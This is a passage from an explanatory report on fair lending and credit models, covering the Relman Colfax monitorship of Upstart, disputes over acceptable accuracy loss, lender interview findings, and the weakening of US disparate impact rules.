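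The public report omits the error score of Upstart's existing model, so readers cannot convert these points into percentages. They also cannot calculate how much fairness improved for each point of added error.

The profit estimates treat the existing model's predictions as correct, so they count anyone that model considers a bad risk as a bad risk, even if an alternative would approve them. Relman Colfax warns that this assumption is false. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who defaulted. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as likely to default. These checks cover only people who had received loans, so the selective labels problem remains.

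Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so both alternatives would directly increase its revenue, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would expect less profit. Upstart could still end up worse off if those funders moved their money elsewhere.

### The dispute over an acceptable loss

The monitor considered Model 2 a likely viable alternative and did not recommend Model 4. To decide, it measured how much the existing model's error score varied across five parts of the data. The standard error of the average score was 10 points, so the monitor accepted any alternative whose average score was no more than 10 points worse, if it also met other conditions, such as not creating large new disparities for another group.

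Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts of the data and measures the uncertainty in the difference between them. An invented example shows why the two tests can disagree:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 984 | 995 | 1,006 | 1,015 | 1,025 | 1,005 |

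The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart would reject it, because it is worse on every part, by 4 to 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is only 0.3 points.

Upstart's test is better for determining whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, and its interval is an imperfect measure of this because it narrows as test data grows, even if the business stays the same. Relman Colfax calculated that with 15 parts, the number Upstart uses, the interval would be closer to 5 points and Model 2 would still pass, but narrowly. A limit on lost profit would avoid this problem, although the parties would still have to agree on the limit.

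The monitor also tested whether small differences in error persist over time. It trained two simplified models on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of the data. This suggests that a small loss of accuracy in testing may disappear in use. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop, which may have given the fairer model an unrealistic advantage.

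Upstart never used Model 2, because it updated its own model before the monitor had finished. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but refused the 10-point approach. Upstart argued that, unlike a traditional bank, it depends on outside investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

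Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a lender that insists on equal performance will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the existing model to do well on one particular score, so alternatives usually do worse on it. The firm had often seen this trade-off in its work with lenders. That counts against the view that the trade-off is a myth, but the firm did not publish data from those other cases.

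Upstart says it has since found a better method. Its *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes training one model for accuracy alone, then a second to adjust the predictions until an adversary can no longer detect a protected characteristic. Upstart claims "minimal accuracy loss" but gives no figures. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told National Mortgage News that the company had improved fairness without reducing accuracy at all. Either statement could be true, but the monitor did not validate the method. Upstart also planned to use it mainly when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80, so a ratio of 0.85 would normally lead only to a more traditional search.

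### What other lenders accept

Upstart's refusal is not unusual. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team dedicated to this work. The team typically checks whether any input stands in for a protected characteristic, then compares outcomes across groups for the models that affect customers most. Outside mortgage lending, lenders usually lack data on race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

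Many lenders look for a fairer model if the disparity is large. But most of the people interviewed described a simple search that removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% to 2% of the original. Several said that removing single inputs no longer works for complex models. As the experiments on school donations showed, a weak search can overstate how much accuracy is lost by removing a disparity.

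Companies varied just as much in the loss of performance they accepted. A former regulator said that several tolerated none, and a vendor recalled modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in the AUC. Another vendor described modellers who rejected an alternative because its KS statistic was 0.49 instead of 0.50. (KS is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom a model flags.) In Relman Colfax's experience, some lenders allow KS to fall by 5%, for example from 0.50 to 0.475.

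Some lenders tolerate less loss of model performance from fairness constraints than from other causes. The vendor who described the KS dispute pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison is reasonable, although a lender could answer that the fairer model could also deteriorate over time, adding a second loss to the first.

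Business executives usually make the final decision, and one engineer explained that they may reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. One vendor called the arguments over acceptable losses "the source of half of my misery in life." Poor communication within the company can also make models harder to fix. Many lenders keep data on race and sex from the people who build models, for fear that using the data would count as intentional discrimination. At one lender, developers learned that they had to change a model but could not see the test results that would have shown them how.

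The interviews show how lenders make decisions but not how much money fairness costs them, because Black and colleagues did not measure how many alternatives lenders adopted or what happened to profits afterwards. They spoke to nobody from smaller institutions, and people discussing a legally sensitive subject may have left things out. Still, the results show that it is hard to infer the size of the loss from the models lenders choose. A company that tolerates no loss would reject both Model 2 and Model 4, though one reduced expected profit more than three times as much as the other.

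### The weakening of US rules

US lenders' willingness to search for alternatives has depended heavily on regulators. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the company searched more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of lawsuits. Unlike most civil rights agencies, financial regulators can inspect a company routinely, without waiting for a complaint.

That pressure has since fallen. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of consumer credit. By June 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the agencies that enforce the Act, had finalized a rule removing disparate impact liability from Regulation B. The Bureau had already announced that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics, and an executive order had suggested that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution.

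The new rule does not settle what the Act requires. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as prohibiting disparate impact, and borrowers can still sue under it. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgage lenders, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. A lender that ignores a fairer model therefore still runs a legal risk, though now more from private lawsuits and less from CFPB examiners. Plaintiffs would usually lack the access to data and models that Upstart gave its monitor.
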